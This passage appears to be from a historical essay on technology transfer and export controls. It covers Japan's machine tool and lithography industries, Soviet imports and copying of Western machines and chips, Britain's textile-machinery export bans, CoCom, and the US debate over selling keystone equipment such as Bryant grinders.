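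In December 1945, the Allies announced a plan to take half of the Japanese machine tool industry's capacity as reparations. They listed some 90 plants, whose owners needed permission to run, move or sell the designated machines. By May 1947 the United States had in effect dropped the plan, and machines from government arsenals flooded the market. The surplus made new machines harder to sell but created a business in repairing old ones, which helped Yamazaki Mazak grow into one of the world's leading toolmakers.

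In 1952 the Japanese government offered to pay half the price of imported machine tools. Toolmakers had so little money that they never used up the fund. Ten leading firms, including Okuma, bought just 26 machines to modernize their own factories, at a cost of 160 million yen (about $440,000 at the time). When Tackney visited Okuma in 1992, many imported machines from this period were still in use, with plates showing that they had come in tax-free.

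Japanese firms also bought foreign designs. Toyoda Machine Works, an offshoot of Toyota, made grinding machines from 1955 with technology from the French firm Gendron. Such agreements could include drawings and help from the licensor's engineers, and so pass on some know-how that a buyer can't get from the machine alone.

According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Japanese government controlled imports through the mid-1960s by rationing foreign currency. This let it admit the imports needed for reconstruction while protecting Japanese producers from competition. Japanese toolmakers could so study the best foreign machines without having to compete freely against them at home.

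A 1956 law to promote the machinery industry set targets for quality, performance and cost, which the government revised until 1970. Kawamura and Takeda's *Machinery Industrialization and Industrial Policy* describes a two-step screening of firms that applied for support. Firms that passed could get long-term loans on better terms than commercial banks offered. The toolmaker Hitachi Seiki got all its long-term financing from the state-owned Japan Development Bank between 1953 and 1963, 61% of it under the machinery law.

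Machinery output was growing quickly before the law could have had much effect. According to *Japan's Postwar Economy* (Indiana University Press), it was almost five times its mid-1930s level in July 1957, while textile output had risen only 12%. That growth gave toolmakers many more customers.

### Numerical control

In the late 1940s, the designers of a new US Air Force aircraft wanted to mill each wing section from a solid slab of aluminum. Cutting away too much would make the wing weak, and cutting away too little would make it heavy. Carlsson (1983), in *The Machine Tool Industry*, recounts how the engineer John Parsons proposed calculating the cutter's positions on a computer and feeding them to the machine. The Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop the idea from 1949, and the first commercial uses followed in 1952. Steering a machine tool by coded instructions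 is called numerical control (NC).

The Japanese toolmaker Makino built an NC milling machine in 1958, only six years later. The electronics company Fujitsu had been working on the controllers since the mid-1950s and spun that business off as Fanuc in 1972. Even Fanuc used foreign technology, licensing electric motors from the American firm Gettys in the 1970s.

Nearly every Japanese toolmaker bought its controllers from Fanuc, while Western countries had several suppliers each and some toolmakers developed their own. Okuma was an exception and completed its own controller in 1963. The CIA's *The World Machine Tool Industry in Transition* (February 1983) reported that Fanuc made over half of the computerized controllers sold worldwide. Fanuc was therefore in the position Rosenberg had described for American toolmakers. When one lathe maker found a fault, Fanuc could correct it for all the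 others.

Numerical control (NC) made automation practical for workshops that produced small batches. A car factory making hundreds of thousands of identical parts was better off with a special-purpose machine, but a workshop making fifty of one part and eighty of another could load new instructions into an NC machine for each batch. Perhaps two-thirds of engineering products came in batches that suited NC. American firms had developed it for aircraft makers, which needed complicated parts. Japanese firms concentrated on small, cheap, standardized machines for ordinary users, mostly lathes and machining centers, which can mill, bore and drill by changing their own cutters. Carlsson reports that making these in large numbers often brought costs 30–50% below those of Western firms producing similar machines.

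From 1955 to 1980 Japanese machine-tool output grew 17% a year, about fiftyfold in total, while world output roughly doubled. Most of the dates below come from Carlsson, and the last comes from *Progress of Japan's Machine Tool Industry* (2025), a history by the Japanese toolmakers' association, JMTBA.

| Year | Japan and the United States |
|---|---|
| 1955 | The United States makes about 40% of the world's machine tools |
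| 1975 | Japan's total output is less than half the American level |
| 1977 | Japan passes the United States in the number of NC machines it makes |
| 1980 | Japan makes nearly three times as many NC machines, but its total output is still about 80% of the American level |
| 1982 | Japan becomes the world's largest producer of machine tools |

In the mid-1970s Japan began to export more machine tools than it imported. By 1980 Japanese firms had close to half of American sales of NC lathes and machining centers by value, compared with 19% of the European Community's market for the lathes and 13% for the machining centers. Japan was a member of CoCom, and by the 1980s its machines were good enough that the Soviet Union obtained some illegally in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case. Japan remained the largest producer until 2009, and in 2010 China produced $14.6 billion of cutting machines to Japan's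 $10.5 billion, according to *The Uncertain Future of Japan’s Machine Tools Industry*.

Japan caught up partly because the American machine tool industry had stagnated. Adjusted for inflation, American output of machine tools was lower in 1980 than in 1955, though Carlsson warns that the price index probably misses improvements in quality. Between 1977 and 1981, American car and aircraft makers were replacing so much equipment that domestic toolmakers sometimes took two years to deliver, while Japanese firms could deliver from stock. In 1983, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, reported that many American users thought some Japanese suppliers were better on price and reliability.

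Tackney draws on Max Holland's history of the California toolmaker Burgmaster. Holland blamed American owners and the Pentagon for the industry's decline. Conglomerates bought up much of the industry in the 1960s and put accountants and lawyers in charge, while military contractors hired away good engineers. Japanese firms also went through a bad slump, cutting their regular workforce by 31% between 1971 and 1976. But an earlier study from the research organization RAND found that the Japanese firms had reorganized at least ten years before the Americans did. By the end of the 1980s, American output was less than half that of Japan or Germany (Finegold, Brendley and colleagues, 1994, *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry*).

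### From cameras to chips

Japan caught up faster in lithography. In the mid-1970s, its chipmakers relied heavily on American equipment. From 1976 to 1980, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought together five competitors, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, for a research project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which meant putting far more circuits on each chip. The project cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government contributed around 30 billion in loans that firms had to repay only if they profited from the results. The companies did most of the work in their own laboratories, but about a hundred researchers worked together in a shared one on problems common to all five firms, including lithography.

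Nikon and Canon, both camera makers, took part as suppliers. Nikon worked on a stepper, a machine that prints one small area of the silicon disk, then moves the disk to print the next. The American company GCA had started selling the first stepper in 1978, using lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Nikon began selling its own in 1980, and by the mid-1980s it was competing with GCA for first place. Canon, which had sold simpler lithography machines since the 1970s, followed with a stepper in 1984. The American firm Perkin-Elmer, which had led the market before GCA, sold its lithography business in 1990, and GCA closed in 1993.

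This fits Rosenberg's account well. Nikon and Canon carried a skill in precision optics from one industry to another, and the project connected them with chipmakers who could tell them what was wrong with their machines. But the project doesn't fully explain their success. Both firms had made fine lenses for decades, and Japan's chip industry was growing quickly and needed many more machines. Chipmakers also found that Nikon's steppers broke down less often than GCA's.

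Lithography may have been unusually open to newcomers. In the 1990 paper *Architectural Innovation*, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found that almost every new type of lithography machine brought a new market leader. The old leaders had money and good engineers but kept judging new designs by the standards of earlier ones. When Canon released a competitor to a machine from the American firm Kasper, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that Canon had copied theirs, missing the changes that made it work better.

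NC may have given Japanese toolmakers the same sort of opening by making some of the established firms' mechanical skill less valuable. To master a mature technology, a follower has to match all of the leader's experience, but when the technology changes, some of that experience stops mattering.

The United States did not deny Japan this equipment. Japanese chipmakers could buy American steppers while Nikon was developing its own, and Japanese engineers could compare the two.

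### State guidance or flexible firms

American accounts from the early 1980s tended to credit the Japanese government with the success of the country's machine tool industry. The CIA reported that cartels had concentrated the production of key machine tools in a few firms, which could then make them cheaply in large numbers. The National Academies' *Policies of Foreign Governments* describes a rule that required firms to stop making most types of machine that accounted for less than 20% of their production if they also made less than 5% of the national total. Some of its evidence came from American toolmakers who wanted protection, including a 1982 petition from Houdaille, the conglomerate that had bought Burgmaster. But it also notes that research typically cost no more than 5% of sales, so research subsidies could not explain much of Japan's price advantage.

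Tackney's Japanese sources suggest that the toolmakers often ignored the government. Their association drew up agreements in 1961 and 1964 to divide production among them, but both failed because the firms were too independent. When the ministry kept complaining about excessive competition, the firms formed their own groups, partly to resist the ministry. By mid-1966 ten groups accounted for 60% of national production. The ministry's pressure may have had some unintended effect, since the groups shared patents, showrooms and research.

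In *The Misunderstood Miracle* (1988), the political scientist David Friedman gave the credit to small and medium-sized manufacturers, which could switch quickly between products. He compared government loans to the toolmakers with the industry's output up to two years later and found no relationship. Tackney objects that the loans were meant to keep a few sound firms alive when money was scarce, and that output closely tracks loans made about fifteen years earlier.

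That is not much better evidence, because two quantities that both rise over time will usually match if one is shifted in time. The bank also chose financially sound firms, which were the most likely to survive without its help. Comparing them with similar firms that the bank turned down would be more informative.

Friedman's small firms were probably more important as customers than as toolmakers. By Carlsson's figures, more than half of Japan's machine-tool workers were in firms with over a thousand employees, compared with 20–26% in the United States, West Germany and Britain. Small manufacturers wanted cheap NC machines that could switch between jobs, and large toolmakers built these machines in volume.

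The government probably mattered most in the 1950s, when firms had little capital and needed foreign currency to import machines. Its attempts to decide who should make what seem to have mattered much less. By the time Japan took the lead, the ministry's influence had faded, and choices such as specializing in standardized NC lathes seem to explain that lead better.

### Learning with foreign tools on sale

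A country that can buy the best tools may still learn to replace them. Japan became the largest producer of machine tools thirty years after it subsidized imports of them, and a similar shift in lithography took about ten years. Sales of American machines, designs and licenses helped create the firms that took the Americans' customers. Japan's experience counts against the idea that continued sales will keep a rival dependent.

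Refusing to sell Japan machine tools would not necessarily have kept it behind. The only test is the wartime denial, which lasted five years, when Japan was also short of metals and skilled workers. Its toolmakers then regained access to foreign machines before anyone could see how far they would have come without them.

Japan's rapid progress depended on access that a denial would have cut off. Its firms could examine the latest foreign models, license designs and eventually sell to American factories, whose engineers told them what to improve. A rival under a denial might still have many engineers, a growing home market and a government willing to pay. It may also have more money than Japan had in 1952, when toolmakers could not afford imports even at half price. Other countries could therefore take more or less than the thirty years Japan took.

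By rationing foreign currency, Japan made its factories buy more from domestic toolmakers than they might have chosen to. A foreign embargo has the same effect on a rival's factories without any effort from the rival's government, and the effect is strongest for the best machines, where domestic toolmakers find it hardest to win customers. But Japan's government could make exceptions for foreign machines that its factories needed and no Japanese firm could match, and Japanese toolmakers could learn from them.

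## What imported machines did for the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union bought enormous numbers of foreign machines for about four years and then nearly stopped, whereas Japan bought modest numbers for decades while its own toolmakers learned to compete with the imports. From the late 1940s, Western governments refused to sell the Soviet Union their best machines. It went on to make more machine tools than any other country, but it never matched the West in the most precise and automated kinds. Central planning also held back Soviet technology, so it is hard to tell how much the refusals slowed it.

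### Four years of buying

In 1912, Russian factories made only 55% by value of the machinery sold in Russia. Under the first Five-Year Plan (1928–1932), the Soviet government tried to build heavy industry quickly, so it had to start with foreign machines. It hired Western firms to design whole factories, choose the equipment and train the workers. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* (1979), a study for the US Congress, American companies such as Ford and General Electric did most of the design work. German firms made nearly half of the equipment, often to American specifications. Some of the factories were bigger than any their Western designers had worked on before.

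The Great Depression had left Western toolmakers short of customers, and for a while the Soviet Union bought most of what they exported. It spent 132 million marks on German machine tools in 1931, 51% of Germany's exports of them, and 160 million marks on 85,000 tonnes in 1932, or 75%. Germany's other customers cut their spending from 126 million marks to 54 million (German statistical yearbook for 1933, tables *Die wichtigsten Waren im Verkehr mit den einzelnen Ländern* and *Anteil der wichtigsten Waren am auswärtigen Handel*). British machine tool sales to the Soviet Union rose from £1.4 million to £2.6 million in 1932 (Hansard, 1933). The 1932 sales were 81% of Britain's exports of metalworking machine tools (Hansard, 1954).

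The Soviet share of British exports then fell to 49% in 1933 and 10% in 1937, partly because other customers were buying again. But Soviet purchases had also collapsed. *Russia's Economic Growth*, a 1934 account by the trade commissar Arkady Rozengolts, puts spending on all imported equipment at over 600 million rubles in 1931, 270 million in 1932 and about 60 million in 1933. Rozengolts credited Stalin with the fall, but the Soviet Union was also running out of foreign currency, since the Depression had cut the prices of the grain and timber it exported. Machine tools seem to have been among the last imports it cut. Its purchases of them from Germany and Britain rose in 1932, while its total equipment imports more than halved.

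### Copying in the 1930s

Meanwhile, according to official statistics, Soviet output of metal-cutting machine tools rose from 2,000 in 1928 to 19,700 in 1932 and 48,500 in 1937. Goble (2021), summarizing an article in a Russian military-industry weekly, reports that domestic factories supplied 34% of the Soviet Union's machine tools in 1930 and 91% in 1937, though the country still imported the most advanced types.

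Soviet toolmakers learned much of this from imported machines. Cooper (1975), in *The development of the Soviet machine tool industry, 1917-1941*, concluded that foreign technical help played a limited role in the industry and imports a much greater one, and judged the industry's development successful on the whole. Copying a machine by taking it apart works fairly well for ordinary lathes but much less well for more precise machines.

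The Soviet Union's lower import bill did not prove that it had caught up. The UN Centre for Industrial Development later pointed out that the industrial countries were also the largest importers of machine tools. A country with good domestic toolmakers still buys the types that foreign firms make better. The Soviet Union largely stopped doing this in the mid-1930s, although Western governments were not yet jointly refusing to sell.

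The best evidence on what foreign expertise added comes from wood processing. In *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development*, Markevich and Santavirta (2025) studied more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish descent whom the Soviet government recruited to work in Karelia, near the Finnish border, between 1931 and 1933. They compared wood-processing enterprises that received these workers with others that did not, including enterprises in a neighboring region outside the program. Output per worker was flat in both groups in the 1920s. After the newcomers arrived, it rose about 60% in the enterprises that received them, relative to the others.

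The gain lasted until at least 1938, by which time most of the foreigners had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges. It was larger where local people were better educated and spoke a language close to Finnish. This fits the idea that much of the know-how passed from person to person. But the newcomers also brought new equipment and methods, and the study cannot separate their effects from that of the training. Wood processing is also simpler than toolmaking.

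### The largest stock in the world

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took large numbers of machine tools from dismantled German factories and received more as reparations, while continuing to build its own. Matthews describes the Soviet approach as specialized plants, standard parts, long production runs and central control over new models. One Moscow plant, Krasny Proletary, made about 13,000 lathes a year, all of a single type and its variants. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union was the world's largest producer of machine tools, and in the early 1970s it had about a third more metal-cutting machines than the United States.

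The Soviet Union's large stock of machine tools was partly a sign of inefficiency. Factories wrote off equipment slowly and had no secondhand market for it, so they kept old machines longer than Western firms did. They also used many machines badly. Even so, demand for machine tools far exceeded supply.

Planners judged a factory mainly by how much it produced, which discouraged managers from improving the product. If a plant with a target of 1,200 lathes a year stopped production for two months to switch to a better model, it would miss its target by 200 lathes and the manager would lose a bonus. If the new line later turned out 1,400 a year, the planners would raise the target to 1,400, so the manager would gain little after the first good year. OTA found that more than 60% of Soviet machine tools were mass-produced models whose design had changed little in many years.

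Equipment was so scarce that customers took what they could get and had little power to demand better. A factory that needed a special machine often designed and built its own, and it had no reason to offer the design to anyone else. Soviet toolmakers had as many kinds of user as Rosenberg's American ones, but they heard less from those users and did not lose orders by ignoring them.

Imported models spread slowly for similar reasons. In a comparison in CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), Western chemical firms took 3.1 to 3.8 years to get an imported plant working after first asking about a contract, while Soviet firms took 6.7 years. Soviet engineers usually began the research needed to build such equipment themselves only after a plant was running. Many of these efforts failed, and those that succeeded often took so long that the equipment was already obsolete. East European officials said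 copying a Western product usually took five to seven years.

Officials also kept Soviet engineers and foreign suppliers apart, so the engineers worked mostly from publications. The car plant at Tolyatti was an exception. Fiat led the project, which used $550 million of Western equipment, mostly machine tools. About 2,500 Western technicians helped install it, and about as many Soviet technicians trained in Italy. The factory worked, but the Soviet Union renewed its contract with Fiat in 1970 and again in 1975. OTA took the renewals as a sign that the Soviets had not improved much on what they had bought.

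In ordinary lathes, drills and milling machines the Soviet Union stayed fairly close to the West, though Western models were often faster, more accurate or longer-lasting. It fell further behind in numerical control (NC) because Soviet electronics lagged in the 1960s. In 1968 two ministries decided to increase production of NC machines, and output rose from about 200 that year to about 2,500 in 1971. The Soviet Union then made more than the United States, partly because American output had fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1968.

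Agreements with Japanese, French and West German firms made that expansion possible. The number of machines is a poor guide to their quality, and OTA found no sign that Soviet engineers had improved on Western computer control. Despite long efforts, they had great difficulty copying Western grinding and gear-cutting machines.

### Measuring the value of Western machines

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union was again buying a great deal of Western equipment, and Americans argued about whether to sell it. Two economists, Donald Green and Herbert Levine, built a model of the Soviet economy to estimate what would have happened if Western sales had stayed at their 1968 level. They estimated that by 1973 the Soviet Union would have had 20% less Western equipment, and that its economy would have grown by 29.6% over the period instead of 32.1%, or about 0.4 percentage points less a year.

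The loss is large for so little machinery. Western capital made up only about 2% of the capital in Soviet industry, so losing a fifth of it would have reduced the total by 0.4%. Output fell by nearly 2% in Green and Levine's model, whereas it would have fallen by perhaps 0.1% or 0.2% if Western machines had been no better than Soviet ones. This implies that a ruble of Western machinery added roughly as much output as ten or more rubles of Soviet machinery.

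Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, tested this with the same data, which covered 1960 to 1975. Weitzman assumed that output depended on labor, capital and a trend for technical progress, and counted each ruble of Western capital as *w* rubles of other capital:

effective capital = *K*d + *wK*i,

where *K*i is capital imported from the West and *K*d is all the rest. If *w* is 1, Western machines are no better than others. If Green and Levine were right, *w* should be around ten or higher. Weitzman tried several versions of the equation and worked out which values of *w* the data could rule out. The table gives the results for one version, with the Western share of capital calculated from the same data.

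| Sector | Western share of capital, 1975 | 95% range for *w* |
|---|---|---|
| All industry | 1.9% | −28 to 24 |
| Chemicals | 4.4% | −1 to 27 |
| Petroleum | 6.8% | −3 to 1,000 |
| Machine building | 3.4% | −10 to 26 |

A negative *w* would mean that Western machines reduced output, and 1,000 was the highest value Weitzman tried. Every range includes 1, so Weitzman found no reliable difference between Western and other capital, but he couldn't rule out a *w* of 10 either. The data ruled out a *w* of 1 in only one of sixteen tests, which was for chemicals. Weitzman set that result aside because its equation fitted the data worse than the alternatives and gave capital a negative effect on output.

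The ranges are so wide largely because the Western share of industrial capital hardly changed, staying between 1.7% and 2.0% from 1960 to 1975. Weitzman's equations explained the growth of output, and a constant share of better machines raises output without making it grow much faster. If Western machines were ten times as productive as others and capital accounted for a third of output, Soviet industrial output would have grown only about half a percent more over the fifteen years than if all machines had been alike. It grew by about 150%. No statistical method could reliably detect such a small difference in sixteen annual figures.

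Green and Levine's estimate was not much more reliable. Brada and Hoffman (1982, *De Economist*) pointed out that Green and Levine had got clear results only by fixing some of the model's values in advance. Brada and Hoffman thought both sides had been looking for the wrong effect. In their own estimates, Western machines mainly made the Soviet workers and machines around them more productive. That is plausible, since one good machine can remove a bottleneck for a whole factory, but their estimates had the same problem, because capital and output both grew very smoothly.

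Green and Levine showed that Western machinery could have been worth far more than it cost, if their assumptions were right. Weitzman showed that the data did not require this. But the data did not show that Western machines were no better either, so his result does not establish that denying them would have been harmless. An average over all Western machines is also a poor guide to the few that a seller would be most likely to refuse.

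Studies of single industries avoid some of these problems. Philip Hanson estimated that fertilizer plants imported from the West, at a cost of about 2 billion rubles, added about 4 billion rubles to Soviet farm output between 1970 and 1975. The net gain was smaller if Soviet factories could have supplied some of that fertilizer anyway. Markevich and Santavirta had a real comparison group, which Hanson, Weitzman, and Green and Levine lacked.

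### Copying chips and computers

In the early 1960s, a Soviet student named Boris Malin came back from a year in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits Texas Instruments sold. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, looked at it under a microscope and told his engineers to copy it. The story comes from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, as quoted in CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025).

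A chip shows very little of how it was made. An engineer with a microscope can see the pattern of the circuit, but not the order of the production steps, the temperatures, the purity of the chemicals or the number of chips the maker threw away. OTA considered it fairly simple to copy a product by taking it apart if the parts reveal how it was made, but impractical to copy integrated circuits this way.

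Chips also improved faster than almost any other product. If the number of transistors on the leader's best chip doubles every two years and a copy takes five to seven years to reach production, the copy has only a sixth to an eleventh as many transistors as the leader's newest chip. Even a copier that makes no mistakes stays just as far behind. To catch up, it has to copy faster or learn to design the next chip itself, and copying gives little practice in design. The CIA made the same point about imported equipment in general. Soviet engineers could see what Western designers had done but had not done the design work themselves, so they were badly prepared to take the technology further.

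The first Soviet electronic computer that could store programs started work in 1951, less than a year after its American counterpart. OTA matched later Soviet computers with similar American ones and found that the lag had grown.

| American computer | Similar Soviet computer | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural 1 (1955) | 1 |
| IBM 702 | Ural 4 (1962) | 7 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 (1966) | 4 |
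| IBM 360 series | ES series (1972–73) | 6–8 |

The ES computers, also called Ryad, were a joint project of the Soviet Union and five East European countries. They were designed to work like the IBM 360, without copying its circuits part by part, so that they could run IBM's software with small changes. Access to this software helped the Soviet Union, which was short of good software and would have needed years to write its own. But designing the machines and getting them into production took as long as IBM had taken with the originals, and IBM announced the 360's successor in 1970, two years before the first Ryad computers appeared.

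Soviet chipmakers also lacked the customers that American ones had. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* notes that the Soviet military was always the main buyer from Zelenograd, the closed town near Moscow where the industry was based. American firms also had commercial buyers at home and abroad. According to CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, Soviet computer users got late repairs and poor help with installation, and their complaints did not reach the makers properly. Officials also worried that the state would lose some control over information if computers spread.

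The Soviet case does not cleanly separate the effect of getting products from the effect of getting tools. OTA recorded only one legal Soviet order for a plant in the computer industry, a Japanese facility for making memory devices. But by the early 1980s the Soviet Union had also obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics, much of it in breach of export controls. It had chips to copy and tools bought piecemeal, without the suppliers' engineers to help install and maintain them, but these did not enable it to make the next generation of chips. Nobody knows how far it would have come if it had been able to order whole factories, with training and service, as it did for cars and chemicals.

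### Denial or planning

The chemical industry comes closest to showing how Soviet institutions performed when the West did not deny them technology. Between 1971 and 1975, the Soviet Union ordered more than $3.5 billion of complete chemical plants from the West, and Western engineering firms were willing to sell it their latest designs. The industry still lagged, and was usually the last in the industrialized world to start making each major group of plastics. Studies that the CIA reviewed found that twenty years of heavy imports had tended to prolong its dependence on the West. Central planning was evidently enough to keep an industry behind even when foreigners were eager to sell to it.

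Denial still had some effect. In the chemical industry, developing a new process at home and bringing it to full production took 15 years on average, while importing one and starting production took 6.7. The two figures end at slightly different stages, but a denial could evidently have delayed a plant by several years. The Soviet Union bought more of the advanced types of machine tool once Western governments relaxed their controls, so the controls had been keeping out machines it wanted. OTA also thought the computer sales that Western governments blocked were often the ones the Soviet Union most wanted.

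Export controls were only one reason the Soviet Union had so little Western equipment. It was also short of foreign currency and did not want to depend too much on the West. Even if Green and Levine were right about how productive the machines were, Western policy caused only part of the loss from having so few of them.

Planning slowed the defense and energy industries less than others. Their imports got quick approval, foreign currency and on-time delivery, and factories put them to use promptly. The government could overcome many of its own obstacles when it gave an industry priority. Western controls mainly targeted equipment with military uses, so they probably mattered most in these industries. An estimate for the whole economy would understate their effect there.

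Soviet chemical firms took about three years longer than Western ones to order a plant and start it up. If planning delayed computers by a similar amount, it would account for roughly three of the six to eight years by which the ES series trailed the IBM 360. Export controls, the difficulty of the work and the decision to copy would have to explain the other three to five, and there is no good way to divide those years among them. Planning may have done more harm in computers, where close contact between makers and users matters more.

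East Germany also had central planning and faced much the same Western controls, but it led the Soviet bloc in computer-controlled machine tools and was exhibiting them by 1972. It had inherited a strong, long-established machine-building industry. The skills a country has before it is denied technology can evidently make a large difference to how it copes.

After the Soviet Union broke up, the Western controls largely ended, but its machine tool industry collapsed. Goble reports that Russia was importing 90% of its machine tools by 2014. Many Soviet factories had presumably bought Soviet machines only because they couldn't get others, though the depression of the 1990s would have ruined many toolmakers anyway. The Soviet Union is a poor guide to how long a denial would hold back a country whose firms compete for customers and have plenty of engineers and money.

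## How tool controls have worked and leaked

Central planning makes it hard to tell how much Western tool controls slowed the Soviet Union. Leaks are easier to identify, because investigators have traced some machines from Western factories to Soviet workshops. The policy of selling a rival goods but not the machines that make them is much older than the Cold War, and Britain followed it for more than a century.

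### Cloth for sale, machines at home

During the eighteenth century British textile machinery became the best in the world, and Parliament tried to keep it at home. In 1719 it made recruiting British craftsmen to work abroad a crime. A craftsman who ignored an official warning to return could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. In 1750 Parliament raised the fine for recruiting to £500 per worker and banned exports of tools for making wool and silk cloth. It extended the ban to cotton and linen tools in 1774 and to machines, models and plans in 1781. Merchants could still sell as much cloth and yarn abroad as they liked.

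Customs officers could search a ship for machines, but they could do little to stop a mechanic from taking his knowledge abroad. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a Derbyshire mill run by a partner of the inventor Richard Arkwright, sailed for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had Arkwright's type of spinning machinery running in Rhode Island. Moses Brown, the merchant who hired him, already owned locally made copies that nobody could get to work properly. Americans had the design before Slater came, but they lacked someone who had used it.

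Others also took British textile technology abroad. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills around 1811, and by 1815 he and the mechanic Paul Moody had a power loom weaving cloth in Massachusetts. Lieven Bauwens of Ghent smuggled out spinning machinery in pieces and hired workers to go with it. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's firm became one of the largest engineering works in Europe.

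Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824, and from 1825 officials could license exports of machines. They generally licensed steam engines and machine tools but refused most spinning machinery, so foreigners could buy the tools to make spinning machines but not the machines themselves. Cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban, while engineering firms complained that Belgian, French and Swiss workshops, often employing British mechanics, were taking orders that British firms had to refuse. Parliament sided with the engineering firms and repealed the ban in 1843.

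British firms then equipped cotton mills all over the world, including Japan's. In the 1930s Japan overtook Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth. The cotton manufacturers had rightly feared that foreigners would use British machines to compete with them, but this took ninety years, and by then Japan was building its own machines.

### A committee without a treaty

CoCom, the West's export-control committee, had no treaty behind it. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a gentlemen's agreement. It kept separate lists for nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, and a single objection could block it. But each government wrote and enforced its own export laws, and CoCom could not punish a member that sold without asking. It had a staff of about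 a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

In 1976 the American toolmaker Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused because the presses could help Soviet aircraft makers, then changed its mind because a French firm was selling similar ones. CoCom turned down the request because France had never admitted to supplying any. The French presses had already shipped without CoCom's approval, so the American firm lost an order without the Soviet Union being denied the technology.

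The allies also stood to lose different amounts of trade. In the early 1980s the communist countries accounted for less than 2% of American exports, but 2–6% of the trade of the larger West European countries and 10–25% of the trade of some neutral countries. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland did not belong to CoCom, and goods could pass through them.

The Soviet Union exploited these gaps systematically. A CIA report in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) describes dummy companies in the West that bought chipmaking equipment and shipped it between countries to hide its destination. The CIA estimated that the equipment and know-how the Soviet Union had collected could, if combined, meet all its military needs for high-quality chips, or half of its total needs. This estimate does not measure what Soviet factories achieved with the equipment.

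Controls that relied on promises about use leaked too. The Soviet Union bought two huge floating drydocks from the West for civilian ships, but sent one to its Pacific Fleet in 1978 and the other to its Northern Fleet in 1981. No Soviet shipyard could have built docks of that size without major changes. The two docks were the only ones in either fleet's area that could take the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers.

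### Guarding know-how

Fred Bucy's panel had proposed a different way to choose what to control. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), drew on four groups' studies of airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that the most important thing to protect was design and manufacturing know-how, meaning the detail of how to do things. The panel called the release of know-how irreversible because a government can stop selling a product but cannot take back a skill that foreign engineers have learned, and they can use that skill to learn others.

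It wanted officials to concentrate on three categories of export:

- Sets of design and manufacturing information that come with extensive teaching. The panel thought these could pass on nearly all of current American practice in a fairly short time.
- Keystone equipment for making, inspecting or testing products.
- Products that come with detailed know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them, such as computers and jet engines. This know-how is usually somewhat out of date, because it belongs to the years when the maker developed the product.

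Keystone equipment is the one specialized machine that completes a production line whose other machines are easy to get. Suppose a bearing factory needs twenty kinds of machine and can order nineteen of them from many firms. If only a few firms make the twentieth, a very accurate grinder, refusing to sell it can keep the factory from making precision bearings. The panel thought computer-controlled machines were often keystones because they are precise, fast and able to switch between products.

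Bucy's panel also said that the buyer of a machine gets the information needed to make a particular product, but not the reasons for the design or the alternatives that the maker rejected. A machine alone improves what a country can already do but doesn't give it an understanding of the whole process. If the country already has a good industrial base, however, the machine may be its only way to make the product in large numbers quickly.

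The panel ranked seventeen ways of passing on technology. Complete factories that the seller builds and starts up ranked highest, along with licenses that include extensive teaching. Trade exhibits and sales brochures ranked lowest, and sales of products without maintenance data ranked only slightly higher. Processing equipment sold with know-how ranked well above the same equipment sold without it. The ranking depended on how actively the seller taught. In an active transfer, the buyer asks for information, tries it out and comes back with more questions, often for several years. In a passive one, the seller hands over something already widely available. The panel believed that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently designed and produced it.

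It therefore advised approving most sales of finished products quickly and keeping controls on those with direct military value. Officials would judge a product by what it let the user do, not by what the buyer promised to do with it. The government was receiving more than 200 license requests a day and seemed to give a product sale as much attention as a deal to teach the buyer a whole process.

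Many members of the panel and its subcommittees worked for companies that exported such products, so this advice suited their employers. But they also asked for tighter control of factories and licenses that companies were eager to sell. They found that in three of the four industries, some American firms had sold communist countries know-how that competitors considered secret, to get cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market.

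The distinction between products and know-how was weakest for computers. The Defense Science Board panel pointed out that a large computer installation trains programmers and managers, who can later do military work, and that inspections cannot prevent this.

The panel expected most leads to shrink whatever the seller did. When two countries improve the same technology in small steps, the follower gains from its own work and from what becomes generally known, while the leader has to find each step itself. Refusing to sell then delays the follower for a while, until it would gain little from the purchase. A conceptual breakthrough is easier to protect, because few people understand it at first. The panel concluded that controls work best on technologies that change quickly.

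Congress took up these ideas in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Wallerstein explains in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* that the act required the Pentagon to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, with an emphasis on know-how and keystone equipment. Bucy's panel had complained that existing lists were too long, but the Pentagon's new one ran to 800 pages.

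### Grinders for missile bearings

In 1972 the US government let the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont sell the Soviet Union more than 160 grinders for about $20 million. American critics of détente cited this sale more often than any other. The grinders were keystone machines that cut the grooves in which the balls of miniature bearings run, accurate to within millionths of an inch. The government had stopped a smaller sale of Bryant grinders in 1961, but by 1972 it was encouraging trade with communist countries, and firms in other countries made competing machines.

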